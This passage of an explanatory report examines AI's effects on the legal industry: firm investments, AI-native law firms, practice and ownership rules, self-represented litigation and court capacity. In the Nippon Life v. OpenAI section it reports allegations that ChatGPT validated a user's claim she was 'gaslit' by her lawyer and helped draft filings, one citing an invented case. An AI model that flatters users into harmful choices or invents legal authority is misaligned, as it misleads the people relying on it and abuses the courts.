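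This fits the premium-pricing model, in which the most expensive firms have less reason to adopt AI because more of their clients forbid it. But the tiers reflect associates' opinions, and a correlation of 0.32 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Firms in the top tier also average about 2,000 lawyers, compared with 1,400 in the bottom tier, so they may use more AI because they can spread its cost over more work. And the survey covers large firms, so it does not show whether the midsize firms that are gaining work use more AI.

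### Large firms' own systems

Even so, some of the richest firms are investing heavily in AI. Kirkland & Ellis, the US firm with the highest revenue, has set aside $500 million for a platform trained on its past deals and its partners' judgment, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race* (2026). Its rival Latham & Watkins focuses more on outside tools and on training its lawyers to use AI. A&O Shearman has announced it will spend $1.1 billion over five years. On a smaller scale, the British firm Shoosmiths built a contract-review system with Microsoft, according to LawFuel's *Shoosmiths Launches Microsoft-linked AI Contract Review Platform* (2026).

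A law firm gains little over its competitors by buying the same software they do, but its records of past deals could give it an advantage because no competitor has them. If a client asks what a private equity buyer usually concedes in the last week of negotiations, a firm that has handled hundreds of such deals could in principle have a system find the answer in its records.

How well this works in practice is uncertain. On Harvey's test of searching a firm's past work, two strong models met only about half the criteria. Clients may also object if a firm uses their confidential documents to serve someone else. And a firm can announce a $500 million budget years before anyone can tell whether the system made its work better or cheaper.

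### Law firms built around AI

Other companies have started from scratch. Crosby, founded in New York in 2024, reviews routine commercial contracts such as non-disclosure and data-processing agreements. A customer submits a contract by email or Slack, AI agents flag the risks and draft changes, and a lawyer checks and finishes the work. *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers*, by Lux Capital, one of Crosby's investors, says this takes less than an hour and that Crosby's lawyers take on direct liability.

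Crosby charges by the document, typically around $400, according to the market research company Sacra. The junior lawyers in the 2024 contract-review experiment took 56 minutes per contract, which would cost $560 at a firm charging $600 an hour. A company using AI in-house, with the costs in the earlier example, would pay about $140 per contract plus the $240,000 fixed cost. It would therefore need

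$240,000 ÷ ($560 − $140) ≈ 571 contracts a year

to make in-house review cheaper than the ordinary firm, but

$240,000 ÷ ($400 − $140) ≈ 923 contracts a year

to make it cheaper than Crosby. A company with 700 contracts that would have hired its own reviewer might now use Crosby instead. Cheaper AI-based providers can therefore keep work out of legal departments as well as take it from law firms.

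The price could fall further if competitors appear. A 15-minute check by a senior lawyer cost about $26 in the contract experiment, a small part of the $400 price. The rest has to cover technology, sales staff, customer support, mistakes and any profit.

Crosby is growing fast but is still tiny. It raised $60 million in its third funding round in less than a year, and its investors include the law firm Cooley, according to Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding*. By then it had about 100 clients and had reviewed 13,000 contracts. At $400 each, those contracts would have brought in $5.2 million, less than 0.01% of what US law offices earned from businesses in one quarter of 2025.

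Similar firms have opened in other fields:

- Fearn files patent applications for startups at fixed fees. It can prepare a provisional application in as little as three business days, according to Hinshelwood (2026), in *Fearn launches an AI-native patent firm for startups*, a contributed article rather than independent reporting.
- Norm Ai, a New York company valued at $1.2 billion, runs its own law firm, according to Thomson (2026), in *Norm Ai's $1.2B Legal AI Gambit*.
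- Vetta, founded by a former Latham & Watkins lawyer, serves businesses owned by private equity funds, as LawFuel's *Ex-Latham Lawyer Launches 'NewMod' AI-Driven Law Firm Targeting Private Equity Clients* (2026) reports.
- Conclusive Legal opened in England in November 2026 and offers litigation at fixed prices, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). It also sells fixed-fee document reviews, which solicitors carry out with the help of AI, as Dino (2026) reports in *Former Linklaters solicitor launches AI-assisted legal document review clinic*.

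Client numbers are a poor measure of how much work AI-based law firms do. Rose (2026), in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*, describes a British commercial firm with more than 150 clients in its first six months. Those clients might have sent it one short contract each or all their legal work. It is also hard to know how much of the service depends on AI, since any small firm with a chatbot subscription can call itself "AI-native".

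Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand founded a firm that has only partners and uses AI for work that associates would normally do, according to Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates*. For example, if a brief normally takes eight associate hours at $600 an hour and two partner hours at $1,000 an hour, the client pays $6,800. A partner working alone with AI could spend up to 6.8 hours on it at the same partner rate without charging the client more.

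Such a firm also avoids paying associates when work is slow. But it trains no juniors, so it depends on other firms to produce its future partners. It is also weak evidence that AI is eliminating associates' jobs, because it never had any associates to replace.

### The Weil bids

In November 2026 the partners of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a New York firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, voted to dissolve it. Crosby, an AI-based firm, bid for Weil's name and some of its internal data, and two other AI-based firms, Scissero and Vetta, also showed interest in its assets, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle The Warm Body of Weil Gotshal* (2026). This interest may not mean that AI firms are replacing Weil.

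The collapse appears to have had more ordinary causes. Betz (2026), in *Wall Street law firm that handled Enron, Lehman Brothers bankruptcies*, reports that it followed partner departures and failed merger talks. Lat (2026), in *5 Takeaways From Weil Gotshal's Collapse*, attributes it to slower profit growth than at competing firms. Partners can take their clients with them when they leave, so even a firm with high revenue can collapse quickly.

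The bids show that AI-based firms such as Crosby lack decades of negotiated agreements and a name that a cautious client would recognise. Crosby has raised about $85 million, but it may not be able to buy much of either. LawFuel notes that confidentiality and legal privilege could prevent Weil from selling many of its documents.

### Who may own a law firm

Most US states follow some version of Rule 5.4, which bars non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing in legal fees. The usual justification is that outside owners might push lawyers to put profit before their clients. Curl and colleagues argue that such rules may discourage experiments with new ways of delivering legal services.

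Crosby has investors despite the rule because it is two organisations. According to Simplify's *Crosby*, a job-site profile, Crosby Legal PLLC does the legal work and Crosby Legal, Inc. builds the technology. In such arrangements, lawyers own the law firm and investors own the company, which charges the firm for software and services. The charge generally cannot be a simple share of the legal fees, because the rule also bans fee-sharing. The ownership rule therefore makes entry more complicated and expensive but does not prevent it.

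Arizona, Utah and England have looser rules:

| | May non-lawyers own a law firm? | May non-lawyers give legal advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states | No | No, only general information |
| Arizona | Yes, with a licence, since 2021 | Licensed paraprofessionals may, in some fields |
| Utah | Yes, in a supervised trial that began in 2020 | Approved providers in the trial and licensed paralegals may, within limits |
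| England | Yes, with a licence, under the Legal Services Act 2007 | Yes, except for "reserved" work such as conducting lawsuits |

Utah's trial is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends some rules for approved companies and monitors the effects on their customers. Curl and colleagues include sandboxes in their survey of reforms. A sandbox can produce evidence about complaints and errors before a state changes its rules for everyone, but the companies that apply may be more careful than those that would enter an open market.

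In England, a company can sell advice on a contract without being a law firm, but it needs authorisation to conduct a client's lawsuit. Conclusive Legal offers litigation, so it needed approval from the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Looser rules do not guarantee lower prices. A licensed firm with outside investors still has to win clients, and its owners may keep the savings from AI.

### Who may give legal advice

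US states also ban the unauthorised practice of law. The details vary, but generally anyone may explain what the law says, while only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. For example, a website can say that tenants normally have a deadline to answer an eviction notice, but it probably breaks the ban if it tells one tenant which defence to raise and drafts the answer.

These rules matter far more for households than for large companies. An in-house lawyer can use a chatbot freely because the lawyer remains responsible for the advice, but when a chatbot advises a tenant directly, no lawyer is responsible. AI-based firms can comply by having a lawyer check each document. *From Process to Evidence* explains that lawyers have to check AI output anyway under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, with effort in proportion to the task, so a routine non-disclosure agreement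 may need only a quick review.

Chatbots often give legal advice reserved for lawyers, at least when people ask for it. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turned 65 court cases about unauthorised practice of law into three-part conversations. The cases involved immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. In each conversation, a person described their problem and asked for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers. The researchers tested 23 models and collected 26,910 responses.

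By their count, 58.4 percent of the responses crossed the line. Rates ranged from 20.3 percent for one of Meta's older models to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models crossed it more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped an instruction that discouraged its models from giving specific legal advice. That change may explain some of the difference, but Fable 5 is also much more capable.

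The researchers wrote the questions to draw out advice, so the 58.4 percent does not measure how often a chatbot breaks the rules in everyday legal conversations. The figure is also approximate, because a language model labelled the responses, and its labels agreed less with those of the two human markers (0.62 and 0.59) than the markers' labels agreed with each other (0.78), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

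Crossing the line is also different from giving bad advice. Four lawyers each read ten of the conversations and found advice that was incomplete, misleading or dangerous. They objected most to chatbots failing to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, for example, a chatbot might suggest an application that alerts officials who could deport the person. This is useful evidence of how such advice can go wrong, but 40 conversations are too few to show how often it does, and there was no comparison with human lawyers.

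### Chatbots in legislation and in court

Escher and colleagues report that few states have updated their rules to deal with chatbots. Texas changed its rules for earlier legal software after a federal court there found in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and similar documents, amounted to the practice of law. The state legislature then exempted software that carries a disclaimer. Such an exemption gives companies legal certainty but doesn't improve the advice.

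One of the first lawsuits on the question is *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, which was still pending in federal court in Illinois in October 2026. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her the settlement did not allow this. She showed the correspondence to ChatGPT, which agreed that she had been "gaslit". She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited an invented case.

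Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which designed the tool and is responsible for what it does.

OpenAI could win Nippon's lawsuit without the court deciding whether a corporation may provide legal services through a chatbot. Illinois has one law that bars unlicensed people from practising law and another, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services. The second seems to fit a company that runs a chatbot better, but Nippon sued under the first, so the court could rule only that a chatbot isn't a "person" who can practise law.

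### Are the rules worth keeping?

The first argument for the rules is that legal advice is hard to judge. Someone who misses a deadline in a deportation case because of bad advice may discover the error only when it is too late to fix. A lawyer must pass an exam, keep the client's information confidential and put the client's interests first. A client can sue a negligent lawyer, and the state can take away the lawyer's licence. Escher and colleagues point out that people who rely on a chatbot get none of these protections, and want authorities to enforce the existing rules or bring chatbots under professional oversight.

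Critics reply that the rules also protect lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers make more of the complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries in a given year. The history partly supports the critics. Kalish describes how several states let almost anyone practise law in the mid-1800s, and lawyers later faced competition from corporations that did legal work. But early restrictions also had a protective purpose. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court justified one as protection against the ignorance of "pretenders".

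The small number of reported injuries is weaker evidence than it looks. People who receive bad advice may never find out, and those who do may be afraid to complain, especially if they are worried about their immigration status. The rules may also have prevented some injuries by keeping incompetent advisers out of the market.

The critics' best argument is that without a chatbot, many people would have no legal advice at all, and for them even an imperfect answer may be an improvement. For someone who could have hired a lawyer, worse advice at a lower price may be a bad bargain. Whether an imperfect answer is better than none depends on the stakes. A tenant who uses a chatbot to ask for a $500 deposit back has little to lose from a badly argued letter, but an immigrant who files the wrong form could be deported.

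A single rule for legal chatbots will be too strict for small disputes or too lax for matters where a mistake would be hard to reverse. States could instead allow chatbots to advise on the former and require testing or a lawyer's review for the latter. Some scholars propose a version of this, in which a chatbot would have to be certified before it could give legal advice. Large AI companies could afford certification more easily than a startup or a legal aid group, so a rule meant to open the market could favour the biggest suppliers.

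## Self-representation, new demand and the courts

Lower prices can bring in new clients, so cheaper legal work doesn't have to mean less work for lawyers. There is little evidence yet of this happening on a large scale. The clearest change so far is that the number of federal civil cases in which someone has no lawyer has nearly doubled since 2022, probably in large part because of AI. People who sue without a lawyer still rarely win.

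### How many new matters lawyers would need

Suppose AI cuts the hours on each matter by 40 percent. To sell as many hours as before, lawyers need 67 percent more matters (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). Whether they get them depends on how far prices fall and how strongly clients respond. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand. If it is the same at every price, then

**new matters ÷ old matters = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity**

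Take a matter that needs ten hours at $600 an hour and costs the client $6,000. AI cuts it to six hours. If the client gets the whole saving, the price falls to $3,600, and an elasticity of 1 is enough to keep lawyers' hours level. But if the firm also raises its rate to $800 an hour, the client pays $4,800, which is only 20 percent less. The elasticity would then have to be about 2.3:

(6,000 ÷ 4,800)^2.3 ≈ 1.67

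If the price fell by only 10 percent, the elasticity would have to be about 4.8. So the rate increases that protect a firm's revenue also make it less likely that new work will fill its lawyers' time. The firm's partners may not mind, because at $4,800 a matter they need only 25 percent more matters to keep revenue level, and could handle them with fewer lawyers.

There appears to be no good estimate of the price elasticity of demand for legal services, and it must vary a lot. A company that has been sued needs a defence at almost any price, while someone who wants a will can put it off for years.

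Many people handle legal problems without help. A 2021 survey cited in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* found that about two-thirds of people in the United States are involved in a legal conflict over a four-year period. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of people sued over a debt lose by default because they never respond.

But people who need legal help may not be willing to pay for it. Someone who owes $1,000 might not pay a lawyer even $300 to contest the debt. A free chatbot could help that person without creating any paid work. Cheap services can also attract people who already pay for a lawyer. Stephanos Bibas, a federal judge, points out that it is hard to help people who can't afford a lawyer without also helping those who stretch to afford one and would rather pay less.

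### Hire a lawyer, go alone or give up

Zhang and colleagues model the choice facing someone with a legal claim, who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 30 percent of the time and puts in drafting effort worth $1,500. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between $5,000 and $15,000. The expected winnings from smaller claims don't cover the effort, and for larger claims the lawyer's better odds are worth the fee.

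If AI cuts the drafting effort to $600, the range of claims that people bring without a lawyer widens to between $2,000 and $18,000. People with claims worth $2,000 to $5,000 now sue instead of giving up, which takes no work from lawyers. People with claims worth $15,000 to $18,000 stop hiring lawyers. A rise in self-representation could come from either group, so it does not by itself show that lawyers are losing clients.

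### The rise in federal courts

The strongest evidence that AI has increased self-representation comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied 89 of the 94 federal court districts. From fiscal 2005 to 2022, the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. It was 11.6 percent in 2022, 11.4 percent in 2023, 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. (Federal fiscal years end in September.)

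Many things besides AI can change who goes to court, such as a new filing fee or a pandemic backlog. To account for changes that affect a whole district, Zhang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same district. Prisoners probably had much less access to ChatGPT, and about nine in ten already represented themselves.

By 2025 the non-prisoner share had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoner share (95 percent confidence interval about 4.8 to 8.3). The gap had already been narrowing slowly before ChatGPT, and adjusting for that trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

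The timing of the increase is less clear than its total size. The estimated effect rose from 1.5 points in 2024 to 6.6 in 2025, but the actual non-prisoner share rose by only 2.3 points that year. More than half of the increase in the estimate must therefore come from the prisoners' side of the comparison or from how the study weights districts. Neither affects the 5.2-point rise in the actual non-prisoner share since 2022.

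The pattern by type of case is good evidence that drafting help matters. The table shows the share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer:

| Type of case | Average, 2010–2022 | 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | +4.5 |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 |
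| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 |
| Immigration | 27.5% | 24.7% | −2.8 |

A chatbot can help someone write a civil rights complaint, which is largely an account of what happened, but a patent case needs technical experts and months of argument. In social security appeals, representatives whose fees the law caps already handle most claims. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form and don't allow lawyers.

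Immigration cases show why AI shouldn't be credited with every change. The share with a self-represented plaintiff is below its earlier average but has risen 17 percentage points since 2022, mostly because detained immigrants filed petitions during an enforcement surge. Immigration cases can't account for most of the national increase, however, because only about 3,100 of them had a self-represented plaintiff in 2025 (24.7 percent of 12,479), while self-represented cases of all kinds rose by about 19,000 from 2022.

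### Debt, politics and other explanations

Two other 2026 studies found the same rise. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, show that the increase comes almost entirely from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded their highest annual total before AI.

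In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards, and had reached 22.3 percent by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. All three studies use federal court records, so their agreement confirms the counts, but they are not three independent tests of what caused the increase.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked economic hardship. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. The comparison with prisoners does little to address this objection, because a recession or a rise in credit card debt affects prisoners much less than other people. About 90 percent of prisoners also already represented themselves, so that share had little room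 to rise.

Other evidence counts against debt as the main cause. People who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, but the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received fee waivers, which are for people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

Self-represented federal filings also rose during and after the Great Recession. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* puts the increase at nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013, while Georgetown Law puts it at 42 percent from 2008 to 2012. Even the higher figure is about half the 86 percent increase that Zhang and colleagues found between 2022 and 2025.

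Georgetown Law also points to the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The retreat may have pushed more people to sue for themselves in 2025, but it came too late to explain the rise in fiscal 2024.

The complaints themselves provide direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026.

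Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable, especially on kinds of text they haven't been tested on. But the detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increase. The sample is a bigger problem because it includes complaints written by lawyers, and probably too many of them. It therefore shows that people draft complaints with AI, but not that AI led anyone to sue.

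Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and other statutory cases. The method scores each complaint for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that language models use often. It flagged 13.9 percent of complaints not written on a standard court form, after subtracting the share of older complaints that also scored highly.

Average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs across all civil cases rose from 4,152 to 6,423, so the increase makes up about 35 percent of recent filings. Other causes may explain the gap between 14 and 35 percent, but the method also misses people who rewrote a chatbot's draft or only asked it whether they had a case.

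The timing of the rise, its spread across the country and its concentration in cases where drafting is the main obstacle make AI the most likely main cause. The 6.6-point estimate is not an exact measure of AI's contribution.

### More citations, but few wins

The complaints that Cohen-Sasson's method flagged look more professional than the others, with about 37 percent more legal citations per thousand words. They also come more often from people appearing in the data for the first time (79 percent versus 70 percent), so a few habitual litigants with chatbots can't explain the pattern.

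But judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Flagged cases also ended earlier. Plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases with a clear judgment.

These figures don't show that using AI hurts a case, because the people who use it may have weaker claims to begin with. Someone with a strong claim may find a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings, while someone every lawyer has turned down may try a chatbot. AI can also add citations to a complaint without supplying the facts a court requires, such as who did what and when.

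Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, before and after AI. Dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while losses at judgment fell from 19 to 13 percent. Wins stayed below 1 percent. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79 to 76 percent, which suggests that the new cases are about as strong as the old ones.

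More people also get something from suing because the number of cases has grown. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Nobody has reported the settlement amounts, so it isn't clear whether the plaintiffs received meaningful compensation or small payments to drop their cases. Cohen-Sasson adds that some people value having a court hear their complaint even if they lose.

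### Has self-representation replaced paid work?

Self-representation has not caused a visible fall in what households spend on lawyers. After inflation, US household spending on legal services was 6.6 percent above its 2010–2019 trend in 2023, 6.9 percent above in 2024 and 12.1 percent above in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. It was already 8.9 percent above trend in 2022, so AI can't have caused most of the gap.

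Federal cases in which every party had a lawyer also rose 21 percent, from 169,308 in 2022 to 205,232 in 2025. But 2022 was a low starting point, and the 2025 figure is still 3 percent below the 2019 figure.

Self-represented cases rose by 19,143 between 2022 and 2025, which puts a rough upper limit on how much of this work lawyers lost. If everyone who brought those additional cases would otherwise have hired a lawyer, there would have been 224,375 fully represented cases in 2025 instead of 205,232, a loss of about 9 percent. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of these people would not have sued at all. The limit covers only federal cases, and more than 90 percent of US civil litigation takes place in state and local courts.

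People who sue without a lawyer also create work for the lawyers on the other side. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites figures from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, showing that employment suits by self-represented plaintiffs rose 49 percent last year. An employer has to answer even a weak complaint, and usually pays a lawyer to do it. So AI could increase demand for lawyers by helping people sue without one.

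### Why cheaper documents may not mean cheaper results

Curl and colleagues accept that AI will make legal documents cheaper, but argue that three bottlenecks could keep it from lowering the cost of the results clients want.

The first bottleneck is regulation, because rules on who may practise law and own law firms can keep out cheaper services. The nonprofit Upsolve, for example, trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a form responding to debt lawsuits. The form asks whether they want to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. A federal judge let Upsolve go ahead, but an appeals court overturned the decision because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test.

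The second is competition between opponents. If a company can write a motion for half the price, it may write two, and the other side then has to answer both. The lawsuit ends up costing the same, and neither side is more likely to win. Curl and colleagues see something similar in deals, where the average US merger agreement grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016.

The third is human attention. Even if AI drafts everything instantly and for free, a judge still has to decide the case, and a company's managers have to understand the contract they are signing.

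Regulation is an obstacle mainly for households, but the competition step also applies to companies, and some recent evidence supports it. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases now have 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other events) in their first 180 days, 38 percent more than before AI. Cases with lawyers have 22.5, up 23 percent. If a client's bill is proportional to the number of entries, the cost per entry would have to fall by about 19 percent to keep the bill the same (1 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 0.81).

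### What happened to electronic discovery

Curl and colleagues' main historical example is electronic discovery, in which each side searches its emails and files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Software has been cutting the cost of this work for more than a decade, so it is a useful test of whether cheaper tasks lead to cheaper lawsuits.

In 2012 the research organisation RAND published a study of 57 cases at eight very large companies. Typically, 73 percent of the cost of producing documents went to review, in which lawyers read each document to decide whether to hand it over. Even by the most optimistic claims, lawyers reviewed only about 100 documents an hour. Seven teams of lawyers who reviewed the same 12,000 groups of documents also reached inconsistent results, with one team marking 23 percent as relevant and another 54 percent.

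In predictive coding, lawyers label a sample of documents, and the software learns from those labels to score the rest. One test suggested that this would save about 80 percent of the hours that lawyers spent on review. Review made up 73 percent of the total cost, so an 80 percent cut in review costs would lower the total by 58 percent (0.73 × 0.80), before paying for the software. At the time, none of the eight companies used predictive coding for review.

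Total spending went up instead. The table uses worldwide estimates from ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence*; the last row is calculated from the other two:

| | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $4.73 billion | $19.61 billion |
| Share spent on review | 73% | 62% |
| Spending on review | About $3.5 billion | About $12.2 billion |

The cost of reviewing each document has almost certainly fallen, although good figures are scarce. GW Law notes that studies of discovery costs differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. As a rough guide, a junior lawyer charging $185 an hour in 2012 and reading 50 documents an hour cost $3.70 per document. In ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, a survey with 53 responses, the most common price for AI-assisted review was 26 to 50 cents per document, which may not include the cost of having lawyers check the results.

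Total spending is the number of documents multiplied by the cost of each. If the cost per document fell by 90 percent while spending on review rose 3.5 times, the number of documents reviewed must have risen about 35 times. These figures are rough, and the spending estimates, which come from a trade publication's model, don't allow for inflation.

This history supports the part of the argument that total spending can grow even when software makes each unit of work much cheaper. But it does not show that opponents' tactics caused the growth. Companies now hold far more emails, chat messages and files than in 2012, and ComplexDiscovery treats the growth of data as the main force behind spending. The totals also cover all cases worldwide, so they don't show whether a typical lawsuit became more expensive.

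Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited. They cite a survey in which large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Predictive coding was not yet in common use, so the figures cover the shift to digital documents but not the later use of software to review them.

The competition argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that legal bills will fall in line with the cost of drafting, but it is not strong evidence that they won't fall at all. Without the software, companies would have had to pay far more to search the same data, or search much less of it.

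### When more work is worth having

More legal work can also lead to better results, so that clients get more for the same bill. A longer merger agreement may prevent a dispute that would have cost millions. John Coates, whom Curl and colleagues cite, argues that agreements grew longer because lawyers were responding to real new risks. In a lawsuit, a wider search may find the email that proves a discrimination claim.

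The competition argument is weakest when only one side had help before. In a typical debt case, the collector has a lawyer and the defendant doesn't. If both get the same AI help, the collector gains little because it could already produce a competent complaint. The defendant might go from not responding to raising a valid defence, such as having already paid. That could change the result without the collector spending more.

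How much AI helps people sued over debts depends on what collectors do next. Georgetown Law warns that companies already use AI to file debt lawsuits in bulk, and a collector that can file twice as many cases may still win most of them by default. The benefit would be greatest if people used AI to respond as readily as collectors use it to sue. So far, though, nearly all the growth in self-representation in federal court has come from people bringing cases rather than defending them.

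### When filings outrun judges

Cheaper filings cause delays when courts receive cases faster than they can decide them. Suppose a judge can finish 400 cases a year and receives 360. A 10 percent increase, to 396, causes no lasting backlog. A second 10 percent increase, to about 436, leaves 36 more cases unfinished every year. After three years, a new case waits behind 108 others, which is more than three months of work.

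Delay hurts some people more than others. An injured worker who needs money now may accept $5,000 instead of waiting two years for a likely $15,000, while a large employer can easily wait.

Courts can't hire more judges when they get busy. Only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and it last expanded them substantially in 1990. In the 54 districts with full data, docket entries from self-represented cases had risen 158 percent per court by mid-2025, according to Shah and Levy. That figure reflects both more cases and more activity in each case.

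So far, though, the extra filings have not slowed these cases. The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about the same as in 2015–2019. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges and their staff may be spending less time on each case. The 180-day measure can't show whether long cases are taking longer.

Cases with lawyers also add to the courts' work. In the 89 districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, total non-prisoner filings rose 29 percent from 2022 to 2025, and cases with lawyers made up about two-thirds of the increase. Shah and Levy attribute 59 percent of the growth to self-represented cases, but they compare 2025 with the average since 2005 instead of with 2022. Georgetown Law has a point when it objects to calling people without lawyers the burden.

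The increase could become much larger. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five.

Debt cases show how a court can avoid delay by taking less care. Annual US debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some state courts handed the cases to assistants or held hearings without a judge. The Los Angeles court that let defective default requests through may be another example.

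Most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, according to Shah and Levy. This requirement doesn't slow filings by people without lawyers. Shah and Levy also say that current guidance forbids federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. If that guidance stays in place while both sides write with AI, the gap between how much litigants file and how much judges can handle will grow.

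They suggest relaxing that restriction or sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist district judges. Curl and colleagues discuss appointing neutral experts and case managers to give the two sides less to fight over, and letting people choose AI arbitration instead of waiting for a judge. Arbitration could suit someone who wants a quick answer on a small debt, but only if the choice is voluntary and not a condition buried in a credit card contract.

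Adding judges would help most directly, but it is expensive. Arbel estimates that moving all $2.7 billion of US civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent. That transfer would also take lawyers away from the people who need them most.

Courts could instead make it harder to sue, for example by raising the $405 federal filing fee or demanding more detail in complaints. That would shorten the queue and cost the courts little. But a higher fee would deter a poor tenant with a strong claim more than a wealthy person with a weak one, and a chatbot can supply extra detail for either of them.

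## How to test predictions about the legal industry

The prediction that AI will transform the legal industry is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nearly any change over the next ten years would count. The prediction that people will always need lawyers has the same weakness. To test either one, someone has to say what will change, for whom, by when and by how much, and what would have happened without AI.

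### Rewriting a vague prediction

Curl and colleagues note that many observers expect AI to make legal services more accessible. A typical sceptical claim is the ABA Journal headline *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers*. The table restates each claim so that evidence could show it to be false. The thresholds are only examples.

| | Optimistic: AI makes legal help accessible | Sceptical: AI isn't replacing lawyers |
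|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of people sued over a debt who lose because they never respond | Number of lawyer jobs |
| Population | Defendants in Michigan's district courts | The United States |
| Date | 2030 | 2035 |
| Size of change | Falls below 50 percent | Ends no more than 10 percent below the forecast |
| Forecast without AI | About 70 percent, if Michigan resembles the country | 5 percent growth |

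Michigan would be a good place to look, because debt cases made up 37 percent of civil filings in its district courts by 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of lawyer jobs will grow 5 percent by 2035, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026). The sceptic would be wrong if fewer than about 95 jobs remained for every 100 at the start.

People testing these predictions most often leave out a forecast of what would happen without AI. If jobs grew by 1 percent, a sceptic could say that AI had replaced nobody, even though there would be four fewer jobs per 100 than the bureau expected. The bureau's projection is an imperfect baseline because it probably already allows for some effect of AI. A tester could instead use the growth rate from before ChatGPT, as long as they choose it before the results come in.

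Predictions are more useful when they specify the size of the change, because the legal market moves a lot regardless of AI. In Thomson Reuters' figures, law firms' total hours fell in eight of the 19 years from 2007 to 2025, and the largest fall was 5.1 percent. A fall in some future year would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect, but a 15 percent fall in a year without a recession would be much harder to explain without AI.

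### What each kind of evidence can establish

The following ranking is for the question of whether AI has changed the industry:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causal comparisons in real firms or courts | Whether AI changed hours, hiring, prices or filings | Whether the comparison group was a fair one |
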